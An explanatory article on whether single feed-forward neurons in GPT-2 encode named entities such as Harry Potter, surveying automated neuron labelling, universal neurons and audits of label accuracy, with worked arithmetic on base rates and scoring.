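# Do individual neurons in GPT-2 encode concepts such as named entities, and does that amount to understanding?

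## What is a neuron in GPT-2, and what would it take for one to encode a concept?

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, announced it in February 2019. The network contains tens or hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, and researchers can record each one's activity while the model processes a text. Some neurons are active mainly on one letter, or in medical prose. Others are active where a text mentions a fictional character, a person or a place, and some readers have taken these neurons as a sign that GPT-2 holds concepts, or even that it understands what it writes about.

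Current models are far more capable than GPT-2, but it remains a convenient test case because it is public and small enough for researchers to have catalogued every neuron. To judge how much follows from a neuron being active on, say, Harry Potter, we need to know what a neuron computes and what "encode" means.

### One token's path through the model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 solely to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Radford, Wu and colleagues gathered the pages by following links that Reddit users had rated well, and left out Wikipedia because many test datasets draw on it (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). Anything GPT-2 learned about Harry Potter therefore came from the rest of the web.

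The model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them and can take in 1,024 at a time. Frequent words get a token of their own, while rare ones break into several. The model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

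Training adjusts the model's weights so that real text scores high on this measure. The objective has no term for characters, people or places. If a neuron responds specifically to mentions of Harry Potter, it is probably because this made the next token easier to predict.

When GPT-2 processes the text "Harry Potter picked up his", it turns the token "Potter" into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version, and adds another vector that marks the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice. First, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so something about "Harry" can reach the position of "Potter". Then a feed-forward step, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at this one position and adds the result. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse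 in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as a running sum, with each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs added to the value from the layer before. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. At "his", a token such as "wand" might get one of the highest scores.

Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier ones to later ones. The neurons are in the feed-forward step, so each neuron's activation at a position depends only on what the residual stream already holds there.

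### What one neuron computes

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write out the feed-forward layer in full, and the part that belongs to a single neuron is short. Let x be the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies before every attention and feed-forward step. The neuron has a vector of input weights w_in, a single number b (its bias) and a vector of output weights w_out. Its activation is

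a = GELU(w_in · x + b)

and it adds the vector a · w_out to the stream. The dot product w_in · x measures how far the stream points in the direction that the input weights pick out. GELU is a fixed curve, GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. So the neuron has a detecting side, w_in and b, and a writing side, w_out.

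For example, if the stream had two numbers instead of 768, a neuron could have w_in = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and w_out = (0, 2). For the input (1, 0.5), the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the activation is GELU(1), or about 0.84, so the neuron adds about (0, 1.68) to the stream. For the input (0.2, 0.5), the sum is 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.6 and the activation is about −0.16, so the neuron adds about (0, −0.33).

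With a threshold of zero, the neuron fired on the first input but not the second, and with a threshold of 1, it fired on neither. Yet it wrote something to the stream both times. A neuron's activation is continuous, and "firing" is a convention researchers apply to it, so a claim that a neuron fires on some concept has no definite meaning until someone states the threshold.

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, and in each the feed-forward layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

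| Version | Parameters | Layers | Width of stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

OpenAI's paper gave the wrong parameter counts for GPT-2, as the company later acknowledged in the notes to the model's code, so older texts list the two smallest versions at 117 and 345 million. GPT-2 XL's total of 307,200 neurons matches the number for which OpenAI published machine-written descriptions alongside *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

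Even 307,200 neurons are far fewer than the people, places, characters and works named on the web, and the same neurons are also needed for grammar, punctuation and spelling. With one neuron per entity, GPT-2 could represent only some of these entities. It would have to represent the rest with patterns that share neurons, which is called superposition.

### Why names are awkward for a single neuron

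GPT-2's tokens never span two words, so "Harry Potter" takes at least two. At the position of "Harry", no neuron in any layer can depend on the "Potter" that follows, because attention carries no information backwards. Unless earlier text identifies which Harry is meant, the stream there is the same for Harry Potter, Harry Styles and Prince Harry. At "Potter", a neuron can in principle detect the full name, but a neuron in the first layer can do so only if that layer's attention step has already copied "Harry" across in a form that the neuron's input weights pick up. Otherwise the neuron can respond only to "Potter", which also fits Beatrix Potter.

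Gurnee and colleagues' findings in early layers fit this picture. They examined neurons that recur when the model is retrained from a different random start. The most common type fires on one word or word piece and almost nothing else, and these neurons sit mostly in the first two layers. Neurons that depend on the previous token occur most often in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 medium. Spelling complicates matters even for single words. A common word may have four different tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it, and near-duplicate neurons can differ in which of the four they fire on.

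Newer models show the same difficulty with pairs of words. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for the single unit that best tracked each of 1,500 two-word phrases. It compared neurons with the units of a transcoder, a learned substitute for a feed-forward layer, built from many rarely active features. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. The figure for neurons rose to 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a recent model with many more of them, so the number of neurons seems to matter.

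A single neuron could still encode a name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports candidate neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B, a later and larger model than GPT-2. It measures them at the last token of the name, the earliest position where information about the whole name can be available.

### Three objects that share the name "neuron"

Literature on language models also uses "neuron" for things other than the feed-forward units described above. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use it for a single dimension of any component's output. Under that definition, each of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream is also a neuron. Writers sometimes extend the word to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split the model's activations into many rarely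 active parts.

A dashboard on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, shows how easily features, residual stream coordinates and feed-forward neurons can be confused. It describes one feature of an autoencoder trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, just before layer 8. The autoencoder has 3,072 features, which is by coincidence also the number of neurons in each of the model's feed-forward layers. The page also lists "neurons" under the heading "Neuron Alignment", but these must be coordinates of the residual stream, since that is what the autoencoder works on. A reader who mistakes the index of a feature or coordinate for that of a feed-forward neuron will look up the wrong thing.

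GELU acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, so mixing the neurons together before applying it would change what the layer computes. In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's predictions unchanged, rescaling aside. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the coordinates do have some special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to a quirk of Adam, the standard training algorithm.

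Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of unit matters by searching Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that would preserve its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. Sets of feed-forward neurons were about a hundred times smaller than sets of output coordinates from the same feed-forward layer. A researcher who looked only at the output coordinates could easily conclude that the model spreads grammatical number over very many units. From here on, "neuron" means a feed-forward neuron.

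### Four claims about a neuron and Harry Potter

Suppose somebody finds a neuron that is strongly active on passages from the Harry Potter books. They might make four claims, each stronger than the last: that the neuron responds to Harry Potter, that it encodes him, that the model uses that encoding, and that the model understands who he is.

A neuron *responds* to a concept if it fires more on text about that concept than on other text. Testing this means comparing its activations over a large and varied body of text. Sajjad and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One starts with a neuron, sorts passages by its activation and looks for what the top ones have in common. The other starts with a concept, marks where it occurs and ranks neurons by how well their firing overlaps with the marks. Looking only at the top passages makes a neuron seem more specific than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski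 found that neurons in the recent model Gemma 3 4B looked about as specific as learned features in their top activations, but noticeably less so when the samples came from the whole range. A neuron can also respond to a concept without being specific to it. For example, a neuron that fires on every mention of a wizard, or on British boys' names, responds to Harry Potter.

For a neuron to *encode* a concept, an observer must be able to tell reliably from its activation whether the concept is present. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, state a strict version, in which the neuron should activate on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept. For rare concepts, "only" is the harder condition to meet. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of passages about Harry Potter and on 1% of all others, in a collection where one passage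 in 10,000 is about him. In a million passages, it would fire correctly 90 times and falsely about 10,000 times. The neuron responds to Harry Potter, since it is ninety times more likely to fire on a passage about him than on any other, but it does not encode him, because fewer than one in a hundred of its firings are on passages about him.

By this definition, a pattern across many neurons can also encode a concept when no single neuron does. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict the concept from the activations. A successful probe may have learned the task by itself instead of reading information the model had already computed. Sajjad and colleagues note that careful studies therefore add control tasks or repeat the test on randomly initialised neurons. High scores can also mislead when a single neuron is tested. On the two-word phrases, the best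 single neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988 (the chance that a text with the phrase scores above a text without it), even though the text on which each fired hardest almost never contained the phrase. As in the Harry Potter arithmetic, this is possible because ranking above most ordinary text is much easier than firing on the phrase and little else.

If an observer can read a concept off a neuron's activation, the information is present, but later layers may not use it. The model *uses* an encoding if changing it changes the output in the way the concept would lead us to expect, so researchers have to intervene to test for use. In an ablation, they overwrite the activation and see what the model loses. They may set it to zero, but zero can be a value that the neuron rarely takes in ordinary text, so Arora and colleagues set it to its average over a dataset in their main tests. Researchers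 can also inject the activation where an entity's name is absent and check whether the model produces facts about that entity. Ablating a real Harry Potter neuron should make "Hogwarts" less likely after a prompt about his school without changing the output for prompts about Sherlock Holmes. Yona and colleagues include such comparisons. When they suppress a neuron, they also check recall about an unrelated entity, and when they inject one, they also try a neuron for a different entity.

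The phrase "in the way the concept predicts" matters because a neuron can affect the output without encoding a concept of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that barely changes which tokens the model ranks highest but flattens the whole distribution, making the model less confident in every prediction. Intervening on it would alter predictions about Harry Potter along with all the others. Failed ablations are also hard to interpret, because the same study found many near-duplicate neurons. If two of them have the same function, removing one may change little even though the model relies on what the pair encodes.

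The fourth claim might still be false of a neuron that passes all of these tests, because a bare list linking the name to "Hogwarts", "wand" and "Hermione" would pass them too. The list detects the name, its state shows that the name occurred, and tampering with the entry changes the output in the expected way. Some people would say that understanding Harry Potter amounts to having such a list, provided it is long enough and connected to enough other lists. Others hold that understanding takes something that no list supplies, but they disagree about what.

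## Which GPT-2 neurons respond to characters, people and places?

Nobody chose what GPT-2's neurons respond to, so finding one for Harry Potter requires a search. The usual method is to find the passages in a large collection of text that activate a neuron most strongly and guess what they have in common. Two websites publish such results for GPT-2. Neuroscope shows the 20 texts that activated each neuron most. Neuronpedia adds written labels, user comments and a field where visitors can test their own sentences.

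A guess about what a neuron responds to depends on the collection of text used to make it. If most of the fantasy fiction in the collection were about Harry Potter, a neuron that fires on any wizard would look like a Harry Potter neuron. Testing the neuron on new sentences helps, but only if they rule out the right alternatives. For example, GPT-2 splits "Eiffel Tower" into the tokens "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". If a neuron fires at "Tower" but stops firing when "Eiffel" is removed, it looks like an Eiffel Tower neuron, but it may fire whenever "Tower" follows "iff".

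### How OpenAI labelled 307,200 neurons

Reading passages by hand is too slow for all of GPT-2 XL. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which OpenAI published in May 2023, the much larger GPT-4 did the reading. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

1. GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 texts. For each neuron, GPT-4 receives the 20 texts with the highest activations, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
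2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. OpenAI calls this simulation.
3. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

If a₁, a₂, … are the real activations, s₁, s₂, … the predicted ones, and ā and s̄ their averages, the score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

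A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score near 0 means they are useless.

A neuron might have activations of 8, 0, 0, 0 and 2 on the text "Thor met Anna in Paris", with one token per word. From the explanation "Marvel characters", GPT-4 might predict 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which scores 0.97. From "people's names", it might predict 10, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which scores 0.53 because the neuron's activation on "Anna" was 0. If the text were "Thor met him in Paris", both explanations would lead to the same predictions and get the same score. An explanation that is too broad therefore scores lower only if the text contains something it wrongly covers, and texts that strongly activate a Marvel neuron may contain few other names. According to the study's list of contributions, the team noticed that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

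Random texts would contain more counterexamples, but most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may hardly activate them. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine the texts that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones.

The researchers had a more demanding test too. They replaced a neuron's real activations with GPT-4's predictions while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They compared this with the shift they got from fixing the neuron at its average:

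ablation score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations) / (shift with average activation)

An explanation scores 1 here if the model does as well with the predictions as with the real activations, and 0 if the predictions are no better than a constant. This score takes a lot of computation, so the study mostly used correlation, after checking that the two measures roughly agree. The study also found that human judges tend to prefer explanations with higher scores.

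### Most of the labels are poor

OpenAI says the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, have an explanation that scores at least 0.8. The scores are correlations, so even an explanation that scores 0.8 accounts for only 64% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

Scores also fall with depth. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. The labels are therefore less reliable after the first layers, where neurons for the full names of characters and people should be more common.

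OpenAI also searched layer 10 for directions (weighted mixtures of its neurons) that would be easier to explain. The procedure started with a random direction, had GPT-4 write an explanation, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the last two steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of single neurons. Some of this gap is expected, because the procedure optimised the directions, but not the neurons, for the score. Still, the result suggests that layer 10 contains patterns that GPT-4 can describe but that no single neuron matches well.

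OpenAI adds that most of the well-explained neurons are "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 could not explain many of the interesting ones well. To find interesting neurons, the team compared GPT-4's explanations with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token. If the table predicts a neuron's activation well, the neuron is probably just responding to particular tokens. The comparison turned up neurons for similes, which depend on more than the current word. The team also found a neuron for breaks in a pattern and one it named "don't stop". None of these neurons is specific to a person, character or place.

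A low score can have several causes. GPT-4 may have missed a pattern that a human would see, since people still wrote better explanations than it did. The neuron may also be *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, or it may respond to something that has no short description in English. OpenAI's catalogue is therefore useful for finding examples, but we can't use its labels to count the entity neurons in GPT-2 XL.

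### Labels that mention characters and people

The technology news site The Decoder quotes one label from the study that mentions characters, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". If the label is right, the neuron responds to Harry Potter but does not encode him, because film reviews and celebrity news also activate it.

Some narrower labels belong to features of sparse autoencoders rather than to neurons. Neuronpedia lists one for "references to Marvel, including characters, movies, and studios" in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Like the features for Harry Potter and Gandalf, it is a direction learned by the autoencoder, which is a separate network, and it may not match any neuron in GPT-2.

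Neuron 1090 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small is a better candidate for a neuron that responds to characters, people and places. Its label on Neuronpedia is "proper nouns and names related to locations, people, or objects in a fictional setting". GPT-4-turbo wrote the label, but nobody has scored it, and the neuron's page shows no activating texts to check it against.

The neuron's position also makes it unclear whether it responds to fantasy names already in the text or to the prediction that one is coming. Layer 11 is the last layer of GPT-2 small (numbering starts at 0), so the neuron's output feeds directly into the scores for the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the second half of GPT-2 medium raise the probability of one group of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. At the very end of the model, neurons that lower the probability of such a group become much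 more common, and they tend to be active when the next token does belong to the group. Neuron 1090 may likewise be active because GPT-2 predicts a fantasy name, whether or not one has just occurred. A list of strongly activating passages would look similar either way, since fantasy names tend to occur close together.

The third case comes from user comments on Neuronpedia by people who tried out sentences themselves. One person describes a unit that fires on Greek figures and also on "Sun Tzu", "King Arthur", "Princess Celestia", "Albus Dumbledore" and "Aang", the hero of an animated series. In another comment, a user suggests that a unit fires on titles with "the" or "of". This user tested a sentence about the video game Diablo, with characters such as "Deckard Cain the Elder", and saw activity on the word "the". The first comment seems to be a reply that gives names without "the".

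These comments are good evidence that something in GPT-2 responds to legendary and fictional figures as a group. Sun Tzu and Aang have little else in common, and neither is Greek. But the list doesn't show which unit each comment is about. One commenter calls the unit that fires on Greek and Persian figures a "direction", and another mentions directions from OpenAI, presumably the mixtures described above. If the King Arthur comment is about the same unit, that unit is a blend of many neurons. Whatever the unit is, it fires on many figures besides Dumbledore, so it isn't specific to him.

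The only label here for an individual belongs to neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia gives two explanations of this neuron. GPT-4-turbo's is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's is "mentions of a specific NBA player", together with repeated numerals and patterns that resemble pictures made of keyboard characters. Neither explanation has a score. Both could be partly right if the neuron is polysemantic and the explanations reflect different passages. But whether the neuron is labelled as responding to a category or a specific entity depends on which model wrote the label, so an unscored label is weak evidence for either.

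### Neurons that recur when GPT-2 is retrained

Another way to search is to select neurons by a property unrelated to labels, then check what they respond to. Gurnee and colleagues did this with five copies of GPT-2 medium and five of GPT-2 small, which other researchers had trained from different random starts. They reasoned that a neuron that appears in every copy probably does something useful enough to have a clear interpretation.

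For each neuron in one copy, the researchers found the neuron in each of the four other copies whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They averaged these four correlations and subtracted the result of comparing the neuron with random mixtures of neurons. They call a neuron "universal" if the difference is above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons are universal, a little over 1%, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

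Most of those that the team could interpret fall into a few families:

- *Unigram neurons*, the single-word neurons that make up the most common family, include alphabet neurons, which fire on a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it, and which exist for 18 of the 26 letters.
- *Previous-token neurons* depend on the token before the current one, for example on whether it contains a comma.
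- *Position neurons* depend on how far into the text the token is.
- *Syntax neurons* fire on negation, plurals or particular verb forms.
- *Semantic neurons* fire on a topic or a kind of text, such as medical abstracts or text that is not in English.

Three of the semantic neurons in this survey come closest to being entity neurons. One fires most strongly on places in Canada, another on places in Japan and the third on places in Latin America. A neuron that fires on Toronto, Ottawa and Vancouver responds to something other than spelling, but it does not distinguish between the cities. None of the survey's neuron families consists of neurons for individual people, characters or places.

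This absence may reflect how the team searched. They inspected many neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests based on spelling, grammar, and the source and topic of the text. A neuron for a person with a two-word name fits none of these well, and Gurnee and colleagues write that their tests leave many interpretable neurons undiscovered. The requirement that a neuron recur across copies of GPT-2 may also exclude neurons for particular characters. Every copy needs to recognise plurals, but if each has room for only a few character neurons, one might have a neuron for Gandalf and another for Sherlock Holmes. Neither neuron would then have a counterpart in the other copies, and both would be among the 95 to 99% that the survey set aside.

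### Names as evidence of a subject

Researchers can also read a neuron from its weights. This avoids the worry that a collection of text happened to contain the wrong passages. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, applied this to the first layer of GPT-2 small, where six attention heads (separate units within the attention step) spread their attention over a long stretch of the preceding text. Gibson shows that together they deliver something close to a weighted average of the words in that stretch. Each token in the vocabulary then makes a nearly fixed contribution to each neuron, and the total contribution of the surrounding text is roughly

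Σ (weight of position i) × (contribution of the token at position i)

where nearby positions weigh more than distant ones. The contributions follow from the model's weights, apart from one scaling step that uses a single sample text. On 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between this estimate and the heads' true contribution was 0.95.

Gibson then listed the 50 tokens that most raise the activation of each of the more sensitive neurons, and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 label the lists. This identified hundreds of the layer's 3,072 neurons as responding to the subject or style of the surrounding text. Neuron 704 separates British and Commonwealth English from American English. "Favour", "Labour" and "BBC" raise its activation, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it. Neuron 90 responds to role-playing games ("spell", "melee", "caster"), and neuron 333 to entertainment ("Hollywood",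 "Disney", "Netflix").

Many of the tokens on these lists are names. The list for neuron 727, which DeepSeek-R1 labelled as about elections, includes "Sanders", "Romney", "Kasich" and "Gingrich", along with "polls", "delegates" and "recount". The list for neuron 380, about Christianity, includes "Jesus", "Mary" and "Peter" along with "Holy" and "sin". A passage about Bernie Sanders will therefore tend to activate neuron 727, so by the definition used here the neuron responds to him. But the neuron adds each name to all the other evidence for a subject. Enough mentions of polls and delegates would activate it without any candidate being named, and "Romney" would raise its activation even in a passage about Sanders.

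A passage from Harry Potter probably affects this layer in much the same way. "Spell" and "magical" are on the list for the role-playing neuron, and British spelling would activate neuron 704. The combined state of the layer could be quite distinctive without any single neuron being about Harry Potter.

Gibson computed the contributions with "the" as the current token, so the lists show how a neuron responds to context but not what it does when a name is the current word. The published lists also leave out neurons that seem to encode offensive stereotypes about gender or race, and those whose lists are mostly odd word fragments.

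### First names and news channels

*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) examines how first-layer neurons respond to the current word. A neuron whose input weights point in the same direction as the embedding of "Chris" (the vector that represents the token as it enters the model) tends to fire on "Chris", and one whose weights resemble the sum of the embeddings of "Chris", "Kevin" and "Jeff" tends to fire on all three.

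For each neuron in GPT-2 small's first layer, the team gathered the embeddings most similar to the neuron's weights and added them up one by one, keeping each that brought the sum closer to those weights. They measured closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For more than 80% of the neurons, the sum reached a similarity of at least 0.5. Some of these sums also use the output of attention heads.

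The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because many weak matches can add up to 0.5. Suppose 25 embeddings of equal length are at right angles to one another, and each has a similarity of only 0.1 to the neuron's weights. Their sum has a similarity of √25 × 0.1 = 0.5. The procedure could therefore reach the threshold with a list of unrelated words, so whether the words belong together matters more than whether the list reaches the threshold.

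Neuron 1844 is the best-supported name neuron in this section, because two methods that start from different evidence clearly agree on it. Its sum has a similarity of 0.69, and the list contains many first names, most of them male ("Chris", "Kevin", "Jeff"), but also "Rebecca". Neuronpedia's explanation, which a language model wrote from activations, is "first names of people". The neuron responds to a category of word, so "Harry" would presumably activate it as readily in "Harry Styles" as in "Harry Potter".

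The words on neuron 12's list include "CNN", "NBC", "lying" and "TRUMP". Knittel and colleagues also found that what this neuron writes to the residual stream has a similarity of 0.07 to the token "Greenwald". They suggest that GPT-2 may have learned too closely from news articles about the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the US election. If so, neuron 12 would connect an individual with his subject, which is relevant to our question. But 0.07 is a very low similarity. If embeddings pointed in random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, more than a thousand of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would be at least this similar to the neuron's output by chance. The list looks more like the vocabulary of one kind of political news than a description of any person.

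### How common is each kind?

The neurons in these studies range from some that respond to a single token to one that might, on a generous reading, respond to a single person.

| What the neuron responds to | Examples | How common |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | A letter, a word or a word piece | The most common family among neurons that recur across training runs, mostly in the first two layers |
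| A category of name | First names; places in Canada, Japan or Latin America; perhaps names in fantasy settings | A handful of published examples, and no count |
| A subject or kind of text | Elections, role-playing games, entertainment, British English | Hundreds in the first layer of GPT-2 small alone |
| An individual entity | Perhaps one NBA player | One unscored label that another label contradicts |

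The boundary between the first and last rows depends partly on how GPT-2 splits names into tokens. "Obama" is a single token, so a unigram neuron for it would respond to Barack Obama without any layer having to assemble his name. It would also fire on Michelle Obama. Surveys would reasonably classify this neuron under tokens, because it would respond to "Obama" in the same way that another neuron responds to "the". When a character's name takes several tokens, earlier layers have to combine them before a neuron can respond to the full name.

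The last row may also be nearly empty because OpenAI's method is bad at finding rare things. Suppose again that one passage in 10,000 is about Harry Potter. A collection of 50,000 texts would then contain about five such passages. Even if GPT-2 XL had a neuron that fired only on him, about 15 of its top 20 texts would be about something else, with activations near zero. GPT-4's explanation might be based on the five texts that stand out, or on a theme that fits all 20. A president in an election year might appear in one text in 500, or about 100 of the 50,000, so a dedicated neuron should be much easier to spot. The lack of well-documented neurons for individuals is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-2 XL has no neurons for presidents than that it has none for rarely mentioned characters. To find out whether a rare character has a neuron, researchers would have to collect many passages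 that mention him and look for neurons that respond mainly to those passages.

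## Do these neurons match the concepts they are labelled with, and does the model use them?

Most published labels for GPT-2's neurons are based on the texts that activate each neuron most strongly. These texts don't show where the neuron fails to respond to the concept, or where it fires more weakly on unrelated text. A neuron whose top 20 texts all mention Harry Potter might not fire at all on most passages about him.

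### One neuron, three plausible labels

The best-known demonstration of this problem involves BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at which ones activated a neuron most. A researcher could have confidently labelled neuron 221 from its top sentences in any one of three collections, but each collection suggested a different label. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described a character taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

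The researchers also annotated lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list held top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the random lists. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Directions chosen at random looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their lists.

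Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the model's vector space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and resemble one another, even if the direction doesn't correspond to a concept.

The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence, not feed-forward neurons, so it isn't very surprising that random directions did as well. That result may not hold for GPT-2. But what a neuron appears to encode probably depends on the collection of texts in GPT-2 too, and OpenAI drew its labels from one sample of texts. The study also doesn't show that neurons are meaningless. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as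 the activation rose in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. Such patterns are hard to spot in a list of top examples.

### Testing OpenAI's best labels on new sentences

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues checked OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL against their "all and only" standard. They randomly picked 300 of the about 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, so the test covers only labels from the top 0.6%.

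The researchers built two sets of sentences for each label. For the first, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, they searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the label. The researchers counted any activation above zero as firing, and for a phrase of several tokens they used the highest activation.

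Two of their measures have names that are easy to misread. The study treats the label as a prediction of what the neuron will do, so that

precision = (concept phrases on which the neuron fires) / (all concept phrases)

recall = (firings that fit the concept) / (all firings)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall here measure how well a label predicts when its neuron fires. Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the phrases their labels covered. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the neurons' firings did not fit their labels. The mean F1 was 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons instead, the F1 was zero, so OpenAI's labels do contain information about the neurons.

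One neuron is labelled "proper names, specifically names related to mathematicians, scientists, and artists". It fired in a sentence about Einstein's theory of relativity but not in one that called Stephen Hawking a renowned physicist, which should be an easy case for a neuron that encodes scientists' names. It also fired in a sentence about a software engineer that named nobody. GPT-2 splits "Einstein" into "E" and "instein", so the neuron may be responding to a word piece, though one sentence is not enough to tell.

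Other errors suggest that some neurons follow wording more than meaning. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", but missed days that did not follow "on". Another, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, activated similarly when Huang and colleagues replaced words such as "minor" with words such as "major". Labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Most of the false firings were on text unrelated to the label but coherent in itself, as we would expect from polysemantic neurons.

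### Why a high score can go with a poor label

Among the 300 neurons, OpenAI's score and the F1 had a correlation of −0.1, so the score did not help find the accurate labels among those with high scores. Every label in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and two measures usually agree less when one of them barely varies. A label that scores 0.8 may still be much better than one that scores 0.1.

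Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but carries the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. OpenAI computed the score on ten examples, five with strong activations and five random ones, and only a random example containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one example in 1,000 contains it, the chance of drawing at least one is

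1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. The label would nearly always get a perfect score.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) later compared 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and their results support this diagnosis. They made correct descriptions of neurons too broad by marking random extra inputs as examples of the concept, which doubled the number of examples. A sound measure should then give a lower score. Correlation did so for more than 99% of neurons when the inputs were a representative sample, but for only about 60% when half of them were chosen for activating the neuron strongly, as in OpenAI's procedure. F1 passed both this test and the opposite one, in which the description was too narrow.

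The audit has weaknesses too. Twenty phrases cannot cover a broad concept, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on machine-generated inputs favour descriptions that are too specific. The audit is also strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. A higher threshold might remove many false firings, but the neurons would then miss even more of the phrases they should fire on.

The researchers also trained a probe on the activations of groups of neurons. With the 16 neurons whose labels were closest to the concept, the F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. Information about these concepts may therefore be spread widely across a layer. I would treat this result with caution, though, because a classifier that always predicted "yes" would score 0.67 if half the sentences contained the concept.

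### Rare names and false alarms

The audit's recall of 0.50 depends on a test set in which the concept was deliberately common. In ordinary text, a particular character is rare, and the neuron imagined earlier, which fired on 1% of unrelated passages, was almost always wrong. Even a tenth of that rate is too high, as another example with invented numbers shows. A collection of a million tokens contains 200 mentions of Harry Potter. A neuron fires on 90% of them and on only 0.1% of all other tokens:

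- correct firings: 0.9 × 200 = 180
- false firings: 0.001 × 999,800 ≈ 1,000
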